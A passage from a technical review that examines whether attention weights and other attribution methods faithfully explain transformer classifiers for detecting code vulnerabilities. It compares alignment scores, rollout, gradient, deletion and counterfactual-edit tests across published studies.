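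The scores are low partly because of how DA is calculated. If every line had the same relevance, DA would equal the share of faulty lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn report that this share is at least 2.5% in three quarters of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions, at least 7% in half and at least 20% in a quarter, so the average must be at least 7% and is probably higher. A DA of 0.12 may therefore be close to what an even spread of relevance would give. That would still mean the relevance scores fail to single out the faulty lines, but not that they single out the wrong ones.

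Truncation lowers the scores further because DA cannot exceed zero for a function whose faulty lines all lie beyond the input limit.

### The effect of missed vulnerabilities

Because missed vulnerabilities count as zero, a classifier's average DA equals its recall multiplied by its average DA on the functions it detects. If LineVul had the recall of 0.86 that Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported, its first-layer DA of 0.121 would correspond to 0.14 on the functions it detected.

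This way of scoring helps the classifiers trained on Devign. Their F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13 are close to the 0.11 that a classifier would get by calling every function in this test set vulnerable. They probably do call most functions vulnerable, so they miss few vulnerabilities that would lower their DA. The CodeT5 trained on Devign has the lowest F1 in the table and the highest first-layer DA, so a classifier can have a high DA without being able to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

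The F1 scores and first-layer DA averages for PrimeVul contradict each other. A classifier with an F1 of 0.17 must detect at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, even if all its warnings are correct. For CodeBERT, that is at least 98 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test. If its first-layer DA on those functions were near 0.12, as for the other classifiers, the average over all 1,055 would be about 0.011, but it is 0.00004. A single detected function with a DA of about 0.05 would give an average that small. CodeT5's F1 of 0.29 likewise implies that it detected at least 17% of the vulnerable functions. At a typical DA, that would give a first-layer average of 0.02 or more, but the average is 0.0045.

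It is hard to see how a classifier could avoid the faulty lines so thoroughly on all four measures. Perhaps the F1 and DA scores came from different test data or different versions of the classifiers. Until someone repeats the measurement, these two rows are not good evidence that training on PrimeVul worsens alignment.

Pintore and colleagues report a rank correlation of about −0.61 between F1 and DA, which they note is not statistically significant. None of the correlations calculated separately from the eight rows of their table matches this figure. They are −0.31 for first-layer attention, +0.45 for last-layer attention, −0.55 for AttnLRP and −0.45 for integrated gradients. With eight classifiers, a correlation must be above about 0.74 or below about −0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

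The comparison between CodeBERT and LineVul is more useful because both use the CodeBERT architecture and were trained on Big-Vul, yet their F1 scores are 0.40 and 0.91. Their first-layer DA is almost the same, at 0.124 and 0.121. CodeBERT almost certainly missed more vulnerable functions, so its alignment on the ones it detected was probably higher than LineVul's. At least in this pair, the much higher F1 did not come with more attention to the faulty lines.

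First-layer DA is also similar across all six classifiers trained on Big-Vul and Devign, ranging from 0.118 to 0.134. These scores may mostly reflect pre-training and the text of the functions. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the top two layers most, so first-layer attention may be almost the same before and after a model learns to detect vulnerabilities. Measuring first-layer DA in pre-trained CodeBERT would be a simple check. If it were also about 0.12, the score would not show what the classifier had learned from the vulnerability labels. Neither Steenhoek and colleagues nor Pintore and colleagues report this comparison.

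### `strcpy` and `memcpy`

Pintore and colleagues give an example of low alignment using a function from Big-Vul that has much the same flaw as `greet`. Line 14 uses `strcpy` to copy a name into memory that may be too small. CodeBERT trained on Devign correctly labels the function vulnerable, but its first-layer attention falls mostly on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 (which contains a call to `memcpy`) and 19.

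They suggest that the classifier learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities because it is much more common than `strcpy` in Devign's vulnerable functions. This is plausible, but the counts alone are not enough to support it. `memcpy` appears in about 7.6% of the vulnerable functions. If it is equally common in the safe ones, its presence does not help predict the label. Testing the explanation would also require replacing the `memcpy` call and checking whether the class score falls.

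In another of their examples, the flagged line is line 4 and the classifier assigns the most relevance to lines 3 and 5. DA does not count neighbouring lines, although they might set up the faulty operation or use its result. If the fix for `greet` had replaced `strcpy` on line 4, a classifier that attended only to the buffer size on line 2 would have a DA of zero, even though the buffer size is half of the information needed to recognise the overflow.

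Low alignment with vulnerable code can come from the classifier or from the explanation method. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, found signs of both when they applied ten explanation methods to seven older detectors, none of them transformers. For one detector, the explanations scored 74 to 92% for fidelity, a measure of how well they match the model's behaviour, but covered only 7 to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability. If the fidelity scores are right, this detector often relied on other code. But the methods also tended to pick irrelevant features, which could explain the low overlap too.

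### Models trained to find the faulty lines

*LineVD* (2022) instead trains a model directly on the faulty lines and classifies each statement separately. It ranked a vulnerable statement in its top five in 90.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for IVDetect, an earlier detector that picks out lines by explaining its prediction for the whole function.

Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with attention in *LocVul*. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to label functions in Big-Vul and a 223-million-parameter CodeT5 to write out a function's vulnerable lines. They replaced any line that was not in the function with the most similar line that was, then listed the remaining lines in their original order. They compared this ranking with one based on CodeBERT's attention, reimplemented from LineVul. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

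| Measure | Attention ranking | CodeT5 trained on faulty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a faulty line in the top ten | 71.4% | 82.8% |
| Share of faulty lines in the top ten | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 43.6% | 79.4% |
| Median harmless lines before the first faulty one | 2 | 0 |
| Code read to find 20% of all faulty lines | 0.61% | 0.57% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first faulty line is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third. The trained model's advantage is largest on this measure, so it mainly improves the top of the list. It identified exactly the marked lines in about 60% of the vulnerable functions. The difference in reading effort is small, perhaps because that measure pools the lines of all functions, so functions with many faulty lines count most.

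In Kalouptsoglou and colleagues' experiment, ranking lines by attention put a faulty line in the top ten more often than in the original LineVul experiment, where the figure was 65%. They attribute the increase mainly to removing functions that were labelled vulnerable but had no information about which lines were faulty, so that no ranking could succeed on them.

The comparison shows that Big-Vul contains much more information about where the marked lines are than the attention ranking recovers. It is less informative about what the classifier relies on, because CodeT5 was trained with the marked lines of thousands of functions, while CodeBERT was trained with only a label for each function. CodeBERT might use the faulty lines without giving them the most attention, or it might predict the label without them.

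The trained model may also have learned which kinds of lines programmers change in security fixes, rather than what makes the code unsafe. Replacing an invented line with a real one ensures that the line exists, but not that it is the vulnerable one. If CodeT5 wrote `strcpy(buffer, name);` for `greet`, the program would probably replace it with line 4, which is correct, but it would probably replace `printf("%s", name);` with line 3, which is harmless.

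Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, examined this step in a similar system. They found that 90.83% of the lines CodeT5 generated did not exactly match any line in the function, even after normalisation. Matching each to the real line with the most similar text put the correct line first in 83.79% of cases. They did not show that this improved on the ranking they started from, and they stress that a line from the function can still be the wrong one.

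Finding faulty lines does not require a vulnerability classifier. *ANVIL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) hides one line at a time and uses a general code model to restore it. It ranks a line as more suspicious if the original differs from the model's prediction, if the model's confidence was low, or if the line is complex. On PrimeVul, this method was about twice as likely as LineVul and other trained detectors to place a vulnerable line in its top three. Since no classifier is involved, the ranking cannot show what one relies on. Good line rankings can therefore come from something as simple as how unusual the code looks.

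## Whether attention weights track what changes the prediction

Attention to a faulty line is evidence of reliance only if the model takes information from the heavily weighted tokens and that information changes the class score. A large weight can mislead, mainly when the vector it multiplies has a very small norm, when the token is a separator or other special token that contributes little, or when the vector already holds information from other parts of the code.

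### Correcting for the size of the vectors

When an attention layer updates token *i*, it adds up a contribution from every token *j* in every head *h*:

yᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕ,ᵢ,ⱼ fₕ(xⱼ)

Here α is the attention weight, and fₕ(xⱼ) is the vector of token *j* multiplied by the head's value matrix and the head's part of the layer's output matrix. The size of one contribution is its value-weighted norm, ‖αₕ,ᵢ,ⱼ fₕ(xⱼ)‖, which is the length of the whole product. This norm is small if either the weight or the vector is small.

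In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma calculated these norms for pre-trained CodeBERT on 5,000 snippets each of Python and Java. They used Wan and colleagues' method, with the same threshold of 0.3, to measure agreement with the syntax tree. The table gives the best head's score for Python in several layers.

| Layer | Raw weights | Value-weighted norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
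| 3 | 34% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The norms agree with syntax better than the raw weights do in most layers, often by a wide margin. The paper gives two contradictory pairs of figures for layer 10. The norms score higher in one (59.5% against 57%) and the raw weights score higher in the other (67.8% against 66.6%). The second pair probably belongs to layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found a head with 67.25%.

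The comparison is not quite even, because a threshold of 0.3 means different things for weights and norms. A raw weight above 0.3 is more than 30% of a token's attention, but Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to run from 0 to 1. The two methods may therefore select very different numbers of pairs, which can change the precision by itself. Still, the large gap in layer 2 shows that a conclusion about which layers contain syntax can depend on whether researchers include the vectors. Saad and Sharma compared the norms with syntax and not with changes in a prediction, so their results do not show that the norms are a better guide to reliance.

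### Attention to separators and the first token

Saad and Sharma found that CodeBERT gives more attention on average to the summary token and the end marker than to any kind of code token. The summary token receives the most in layers 2 to 4, and the end marker peaks between layers 5 and 7. However, both contribute less than identifiers and punctuation when measured by value-weighted norm. Their explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the input is useful to it, so the surplus goes to tokens that add little. Sharma and Fard had earlier found much less attention to the summary token, but they studied a BERT model that they had trained themselves on Java.

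An attention sink is a token that attracts attention regardless of its content. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied one in a 124-million-parameter language model. They used 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, and a third of the inputs were code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the input gave 56% of their attention to the first position, compared with about 3% under an even spread.

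They then changed the model to find the cause. Erasing the content of the first token left the share at 56%. The model represents word order with a vector for each position, and replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced the share to 1.7%. The attention therefore depended on the token's position, not its content. GPT-2 is a decoder, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks in other architectures can arise in other ways, so CodeBERT's may have a different cause.

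Sinks also distort the alignment scores. If a token gives 0.56 of its attention to the summary token, only 0.44 remains for the code, and at most one code token can exceed a threshold of 0.3. But discarding all attention to the summary token would be a mistake in a fine-tuned classifier, because its vector may pass information about the label to other tokens. Saad and Sharma measured only the pre-trained model.

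### Following attention back through the layers

In a CodeBERT classifier, most of the last layer's attention weights have no effect on the label. The classification layer uses only the summary token's final vector, so for an input of 40 tokens, 39 of the 40 rows in each last-layer attention table could change without changing the class score. The last-layer relevance score of Pintore and colleagues adds up attention from every row, so almost all the weights it includes cannot affect the output. In a model that averages the final vectors of all tokens, every row can affect the output.

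Attention rollout is a method that starts from the summary token's row and traces its weights back to the input. Rahman and Sharmin (2022), in *Explaining CodeBERT’s prediction for Vulnerability Detection using Markov chain and Integrated Gradient*, use a version of it. Let A₁ to A₁₂ be the attention tables of the 12 layers, each averaged over its heads:

r₀ = the summary token's row of A₁₂

rₖ = ½ rₖ₋₁ + ½ rₖ₋₁ A₁₂₋ₖ

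The calculation ends at the first layer, with *k* = 11. The first half of the formula is there because a transformer layer adds its output to a token's previous vector instead of replacing it.

Suppose a model has two layers, and in the second the summary token gives 0.8 of its attention to `strcpy`, 0.1 to `printf` and 0.1 to itself. In the first layer, `strcpy` and `printf` each give 0.8 to `printf`, 0.1 to `strcpy` and 0.1 to the summary token, while the summary token gives 0.8 to itself and 0.1 to each of the others. Rollout then gives `strcpy` 0.45 and `printf` 0.42. The raw last-layer weights, 0.8 and 0.1, don't show that much of the information the summary token gets from `strcpy` came from `printf`.

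This result depends on weighting a token's old vector and the attention output equally. If the old vector were given zero weight, `printf` would get 0.73 and `strcpy` 0.10. Rollout also ignores the length of the value vectors and averages heads that may do quite different things. It produces the same scores whether one wants to explain why the classifier chose "vulnerable" or why it did not choose "safe".

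Rahman and Sharmin address this last problem by multiplying each token's rollout value by its integrated-gradients score. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on functions from Devign and Big-Vul and ranked the lines within each of the 865 vulnerable functions in the test set. Their method put a faulty line in the top ten for 65.66% of these functions, compared with 63.09% for integrated gradients alone, a difference of about 22 functions. They did not test raw attention or rollout alone, so it is hard to tell how much the attention weights added. As with LineVul, finding more faulty lines does not make the explanation more faithful.

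### Whether a token raises or lowers the class score

Attention weights and value-weighted norms are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a token that supports the predicted label from one that counts against it. Combining attention with gradients can. If *s* is the class score, the gradient ∂s/∂α gives how fast the score changes as a weight increases, and the product

α × ∂s/∂α

estimates how much the score would fall if a researcher set that weight to zero. The estimate is exact only if the score changes in a straight line.

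| Token | Weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| `buf` | 0.67 | −0.6 | −0.40 |
| `name` | 0.24 | 5.0 | 1.20 |

With these invented gradients, `buf` has the largest weight but lowers the score for "vulnerable", while `name` raises it a lot.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the part of the input that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the explanation implied. For raw attention, it moved the wrong way in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. For attention times gradient, the figures were 2%, 3% and 6%. Value-weighted norms did about as badly as raw attention, because a norm is never negative and so can't show whether an input raises or lowers the model's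 confidence.

The test somewhat favours the gradient method, because Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a token, and one of them sets the token's attention weights to zero, which is the effect the product estimates. Still, the results for raw attention are a serious problem for anyone who takes the most-attended line as the reason for a warning. Errors also became more frequent as they added layers to their text models, which had at most a few. Errors may be more frequent still in code classifiers with 12 layers, but none of the models in the study processed code.

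### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known tests of whether attention explains a prediction used recurrent networks. These networks read a text word by word and keep a running state, and a single attention layer then weights the states before the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance. When they shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, they often got almost the same prediction. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

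In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Changing larger weights tended to affect the output more, but rankings based on gradients often predicted these effects better. Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy indicator of importance, which is more moderate than Jain and Wallace's conclusion and fits the evidence better.

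Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and replied mainly to the experiments with substituted weights. Their first objection was that some of the tasks do not need attention. On a news dataset, a network with equal weights on every word had an F1 score of 0.960, almost the same as 0.964 with learned weights. Substituting other weights could hardly change the predictions on that dataset, so the test there is weak evidence about attention in networks that need it.

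They also trained a simpler network that processed each word on its own and had to use a fixed set of attention weights. If the original network's weights marked useful words, those weights should help the simpler network too. The last column of the table uses weights from a network they trained to make similar predictions to the original with very different attention.

| Task | Original network | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
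|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they were not arbitrary. On three, the alternative weights were much worse, which is good evidence that the original ones mark words that matter. On the anaemia task the two sets worked equally well, so there the original weights are at most one explanation among several. Also, the weights' usefulness to another network shows that the words are informative, but not how much the original network's output depended on each.

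Bastings and Filippova describe a method that trains a model to put little attention on chosen words even though its predictions demonstrably rely on them. Low attention therefore cannot prove that a word is unimportant. The result does not show that attention is misleading in models trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training does not reward a model for hiding which words it relies on.

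The poor correlations with gradient-based measures are weaker evidence against attention weights than they seem, because those measures may be wrong themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compares attribution methods on ModernBERT, a recent transformer, and finds that the methods systematically favour certain positions and tokens, such as commas and full stops. A disagreement between attention and integrated gradients could therefore come from a flaw in either one.

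### Masking tokens and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tested each measure without comparing it with another. They masked the 10% of tokens that the measure ranked highest, retrained the model on the masked texts, recalculated the ranking with the new model, and repeated this until they had masked every token. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall faster than it does with random masking.

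Recalculating the ranking after each round of masking accounts for redundancy. A review might contain both "great" and "I really liked it", and a model might use only the first. A faithful method would rank "great" highest, but masking it would barely reduce performance, because the retrained model could use the other phrase. The new ranking should place that phrase high, so that the next round masks it.

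In the table, a method scores 0 if it did as well as random masking, below 0 if it did worse, and 100 if performance fell immediately to the level it reaches with everything masked.

| Task | Attention, recurrent | Integrated gradients, recurrent | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of anaemia | 7.6 | 4.9 | 12.5 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 15.7 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 36.5 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
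| Artificial questions about a story | 77.7 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Madsen and colleagues found that attention was among the most faithful explanation methods for recurrent networks on seven of eight datasets, all but the one on sentence sentiment. This contradicts the blanket claim that attention is not explanation, but attention's scores varied widely between tasks. Rankings could also change with the model. On sentence implication, integrated gradients went from the worst method to the best when RoBERTa replaced the recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers have to test faithfulness separately for each model and task.

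CodeBERT shares RoBERTa's architecture, so results for RoBERTa would be the most relevant to code classifiers. Madsen and colleagues did not score attention for RoBERTa, however, because there is no single accepted way to turn the weights of many heads and layers into one ranking. Among these tests on natural language, only Liu and colleagues assessed attention weights in transformers, and the models they tested answered questions about images.

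The retraining test has two weaknesses that would also affect code models. Each round trains a new classifier, so the test evaluates a kind of model and not the particular classifier that produced a warning. The masks can also reveal the label. If a method masks `strcpy` mainly in vulnerable functions, the retrained classifier can learn that a visible `strcpy` means "safe". Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

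### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most researchers test explanations by removing tokens from the input and measuring the same model again, without retraining it. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when they remove the tokens that an explanation selects. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those tokens. A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

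Suppose a classifier gives `greet` a 0.90 probability of being vulnerable, and three explanations each select eight of its 40 tokens.

| Selected tokens | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence the classifier uses | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| One of two equally good clues | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Random tokens | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

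The second row shows why one needs both scores. If the classifier labels a function vulnerable when it contains either a fixed-size buffer or a `strcpy`, and a function contains both, removing one changes the prediction little because the other remains. Comprehensiveness alone would then make a real clue look almost as unimportant as random tokens. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem for parts of a model, where removing either of two redundant parts has little effect but removing both has a large one.

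*How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?* (Roy, Roy and Roy, 2026) uses both scores to compare seven explanation methods on four transformers for code. Roy, Roy and Roy developed one of the methods, CoScoreX, because existing methods often gave unstable or inconsistent results on code. It scores a token by comparing the code with similar examples and with examples from the opposite class. CoScoreX was competitive and stable across models and tasks, especially at finding small sets of tokens that were enough to preserve the prediction. It does not derive its scores from attention weights, so its success is not evidence that those weights are faithful.

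### Faithful explanations that miss the vulnerable lines

Cheng and colleagues made detailed measurements for vulnerability detection, but on graph and recurrent networks. Their fidelity score for the recurrent detectors is comprehensiveness averaged over functions. For the graph detectors, they used two scores, one equivalent to comprehensiveness and the other to one minus sufficiency. The second score was of little use on Big-Vul, where even random selections scored well.

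The contrast between fidelity of 74 to 92% and coverage of 7 to 64% comes from applying one method, GNNExplainer, to one graph network, IVDetect, on SARD, a collection of test programs with known bugs. Coverage probably varied so widely partly because the number of selected statements ranged from one to seven. If three lines trigger a bug, one selected statement can cover at most a third of them.

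TokenLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a function as a plain sequence of tokens, is closer to a CodeBERT classifier. The table shows its results when each method selected seven tokens. Coverage is the share the method selected out of all tokens on the lines the fix changed.

| Method | Fidelity, SARD | Coverage, SARD | Fidelity, Big-Vul | Coverage, Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
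| LIME | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Highest possible coverage | | 0.85 | | 0.30 |

On SARD, relevance propagation found the tokens with the largest effect on the class score but covered fewer of the lines changed by the fix than DeepLift, which had the lowest fidelity of the four methods. On Big-Vul, it covered slightly fewer of those lines than random tokens did, although changing the tokens it selected reduced the class score far more than changing random ones. Researchers who chose a method by its overlap with the fix would therefore have picked one that was worse at identifying the tokens that affected this detector's score.

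Cheng and colleagues suggest that coverage of the triggering lines is low because a line such as `strcpy(buf, name)` can appear in both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function, so it does not help a detector tell them apart. A detector trained on such pairs should rely instead on the lines that the fix changes. But the methods often missed these lines too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

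None of the ten methods used attention weights, so these results cannot show how faithful attention is in a transformer.

### The problem with deleting tokens

All these scores rest on the assumption that a change in probability comes from the loss of information, but deleting tokens also creates code unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Without `name`, the copy in `greet` becomes `strcpy(buf, );`, which does not compile. If the probability of "vulnerable" then falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the classifier may have relied on `name`, or it may respond unpredictably to broken code. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because keeping only eight of 40 tokens leaves almost nothing that resembles a function.

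Replacing tokens with a mask symbol preserves the input's length and the positions of the other tokens. CodeBERT's pre-training also used this symbol, but hid only 15% of the tokens. A comprehensiveness test that masks eight of 40 tokens hides 20%, which is fairly close, but the matching sufficiency test hides the other 80%. Fine-tuning on complete functions may also have changed how the classifier responds to masks. Liu and colleagues averaged over deleting tokens, masking them and blocking attention to them. This makes a result less dependent on one kind of damage, but the input is still abnormal.

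*LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes using a language model to produce fluent rewrites instead of broken text. For code, this would give the classifier functions that look like real ones, but a rewrite can change several things at once. If a language model replaces `strcpy(buf, name)` with `strncpy(buf, name, sizeof buf)`, it removes both the name `strcpy` and the overflow. If the class score then drops, the cause could be the added size limit or only the missing name.

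## Tests that change the code

Editing a program is a direct test of whether a classifier relies on a property, provided that the edit changes only that property and the code still looks normal. The classifier's label should stay the same after an edit that keeps the vulnerability, such as renaming a variable, and change after one that removes it, such as adding a bounds check.

| Edit to `greet` | Program's behaviour | Can it overflow? | Correct label |
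|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `buf` to `a` | same | yes | vulnerable |
| Put the whole function on one line | same | yes | vulnerable |
| Add `if (0 == 1) return;` at the top | same | yes | vulnerable |
| Shrink the buffer to 15 bytes | different | yes | vulnerable |
| Add `if (strlen(name) < sizeof buf)` before the copy | different | no | safe |
| Add the same check with `<=` | different | yes | vulnerable |

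A classifier that labels every function vulnerable gets the first four rows right, so a stable label there is not evidence that it relies on the overflow. If the label changes in any of those rows, the classifier relies on something else. The last two rows both add a length check, and with it the words `if`, `strlen` and `sizeof`, but the code in the last row still overflows. A classifier may have learned to associate these words with safe code, in which case it would label both versions safe.

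### Edits that keep or remove the bug

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, edited programs from SARD, a collection of test programs with known bugs. Some edits kept the bug and others removed it. They trained LineVul and four other detectors on SARD and covered ten common kinds of bug. In one of their examples, a program reserves ten bytes and copies ten integers into them. To keep the bug, their tool reserves one byte less or copies one byte more. To remove it, the tool enlarges the buffer to fit the copy or shortens the copy to fit the buffer.

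On average, the five detectors wrongly changed their prediction after about 2% of the edits that kept the bug, and wrongly left it unchanged after about 84% of the edits that removed the bug. LineVul never changed its prediction after either kind of edit, so its perfect score on the edits that kept the bug means little. Many of the edits that remove a bug change only a number, so the result is good evidence that LineVul doesn't compare the size of a buffer with the size of a copy. It could still rely on the presence of a buffer or a copy.

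Das and colleagues also replaced the names programmers had chosen in the code with neutral ones. LineVul's precision fell by 68 points, but its recall fell by less than one point. It still flagged about as many vulnerable functions, so the loss of precision must come from safe functions that it now flagged as well. Apparently it had used the original names to recognise these functions as safe. The names in SARD may reveal the label, since one of its vulnerable functions is called `bad`.

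Das and colleagues exposed another shortcut in two graph networks, DeepWukong and ReVeal. When they inserted the dead code `if(0==1) return;` at the start of each function, DeepWukong's recall fell by 29 points and ReVeal's by 21. They found 326 SARD files in which the repair consists of a condition that can never be true, and suggest that the detectors learned to treat such conditions as a sign of a fix. They did not try this edit on LineVul.

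### Deleting code while the prediction holds

These tests require a researcher to guess which property matters. Program reduction starts without a guess and deletes as much code as possible while the prediction stays the same. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, adapted the procedure from delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program:

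1. Split the program into two parts and run the model on each part alone. If one of them gets the original prediction, continue with that part.
2. Otherwise, remove one part at a time and run the model on what is left. If the prediction holds, continue with the shorter program.
3. If neither step works, split the program into twice as many parts and try again.
4. Stop when the parts are single tokens and removing any one of them changes the prediction.

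In one example, Code2Vec, a model that guesses a method's name from its body, correctly predicts `onCreate` for a Java method from an Android app. A programmer could work out the name from the call to the parent class or from the Android functions in the body. In this case the procedure deleted single characters until the method was reduced to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. Code2Vec still predicted `onCreate` with a score of 0.79, so it needed only a call with the same name.

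Rabin and colleagues then checked whether the surviving tokens were also the most attended. If *k* tokens survived, they took about *k* of the most attended tokens from the original program and measured how many of the survivors were among them. They do not report a chance level, but randomly chosen tokens would match the survivors in proportion to the share of the program that survives.

| Model | Task | Tokens removed | Survivors with high attention | Chance level |
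|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | Name a Java method | 62% | 64% | about 38% |
| Code2Seq | Name a Java method | 61% | 73% | about 39% |
| Transformer | Find a wrongly used variable in Python | 89% of removable tokens | 86% | roughly 20–50% |

The overlap is well above chance for the two models that name methods. The transformer's 86% is harder to interpret because the procedure could not delete any occurrence of a variable, so most of what it left in the code is variables, whatever the model relied on. The high overlap may mean only that this transformer attends strongly to variables, as Sharma and Fard found for their BERT model.

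Even when any token can be removed, the remaining tokens are only sufficient for the prediction. The model may have used other evidence in the full program and relied on these tokens only after that evidence was removed. Most of the shortened programs are also invalid code. In the method-naming task, only about 37 of the 350 candidates per program could be parsed.

Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, fixed the second problem by deleting whole branches of the syntax tree only where the grammar allows it. This removed 20% more tokens than the earlier procedure in half the time. They also used the surviving tokens to construct altered programs that could make the models mispredict for up to 65% of the inputs. This is better evidence of reliance than survival alone, because it shows that changes involving these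 tokens affect the model's prediction on the full program.

Reduction has an additional difficulty with vulnerability classifiers. They have only two labels and may assign one of them to almost any input, whereas a model that names methods chooses from a huge vocabulary and so needs a fairly specific clue to keep its prediction. If a classifier labels an empty function vulnerable, the procedure can delete all of `greet` without showing why the classifier flagged it. Reduction is more useful when a clue survives. According to Rabin and colleagues, Suneja and colleagues reduced functions that a detector had flagged and checked whether the vulnerability was still there. They concluded from the cases where it was missing that the detector had learned noise from the dataset.

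### AutoFocus and the cost of testing

AutoFocus (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2019) compares attention with deletion more directly. It deletes statements from a program, measures how the model's output changes, and combines those changes with the attention weights to rank the statements. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) describe its attention scores as highly correlated with the effects of removing statements, but the 2022 paper on syntax-guided reduction objects that attention often correlates poorly with the key elements of a program.

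The AutoFocus and program reduction results could both be right, because AutoFocus ranks statements and program reduction selects tokens. Attention might be high on the statement the classifier relies on but not on the right token within it. Statement length could also produce a correlation between attention and the effect of deletion, since a longer statement may collect more attention and deleting it damages the program more.

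The same overlap can also be described in different ways. Rabin and colleagues (2021) call the shared tokens "a large portion" but also write that Code2Vec's attention correlates poorly with the essential tokens. The overlap is 64%, where chance gives 38%, which falls somewhere between those two descriptions.

Attention remains popular partly because it is much faster than testing edits. Reducing a program with Code2Vec took 106 seconds on average, because the procedure had to parse hundreds of candidates and run the model on the valid ones. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) estimates that this would take hundreds of hours for 10,000 functions, compared with two minutes for its own method, which uses attention to choose the tokens to keep. Attention is therefore a reasonable way to decide which edits to try first, but researchers still have to make the edits.

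### Counterfactual edits

Deleting tokens often breaks the code, so Cito and colleagues replace them instead. They define a counterfactual explanation as an edit that changes both the model's prediction and the correct answer, while keeping the program similar to the code the model was trained on. An adversarial example also changes the prediction, but the correct answer stays the same and the code need not look natural.

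The algorithm searches for edits that change the classifier's prediction. It hides a token, uses a language model to generate plausible replacements, and runs the classifier on each new version. If no version changes the prediction, it hides another token as well and tries again. In one example, a classifier at Facebook predicts that a code change will slow a program down. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` reverses the prediction, so a developer knows which call to look at.

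Cito and colleagues tested their method, which finds small code edits that change a classifier's prediction, on transformers similar to BERT. For a classifier that detects the spread of untrusted data, they compared the edits with reasons that experts had written down. At least one of the top five edits matched the experts' reason in 10 of 11 cases. The researchers had started with 30 code changes but dropped those for which the algorithm found no edit of five tokens or fewer, so the method works less often than 10 times in 11. Agreement with experts is also evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. The change in prediction after each edit is better evidence of what the classifier relies on.

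They also ran a method that deletes tokens until the prediction changes. It found no explanation in four of the 11 cases, and their own method matched or beat it in 10. They did not measure whether the replaced tokens had high attention weights.

For vulnerability detection, the second condition is the weak point because the algorithm can't check whether the correct answer has changed. Cito and colleagues argue that an accurate model makes this check mostly unnecessary, since its prediction will usually change when the correct answer does. A CodeBERT classifier with an F1 score of 0.40 on Big-Vul is not accurate enough for that. Suppose the algorithm changes `char buf[16]` to `char buf[64]` in `greet` and the label becomes "safe". The edit looks natural, but a long enough name still overflows the buffer, and someone has to read the edited function to know that the classifier made a mistake.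 The edit still shows that the classifier's output depends on the number.

### Vulnerable functions patched by hand

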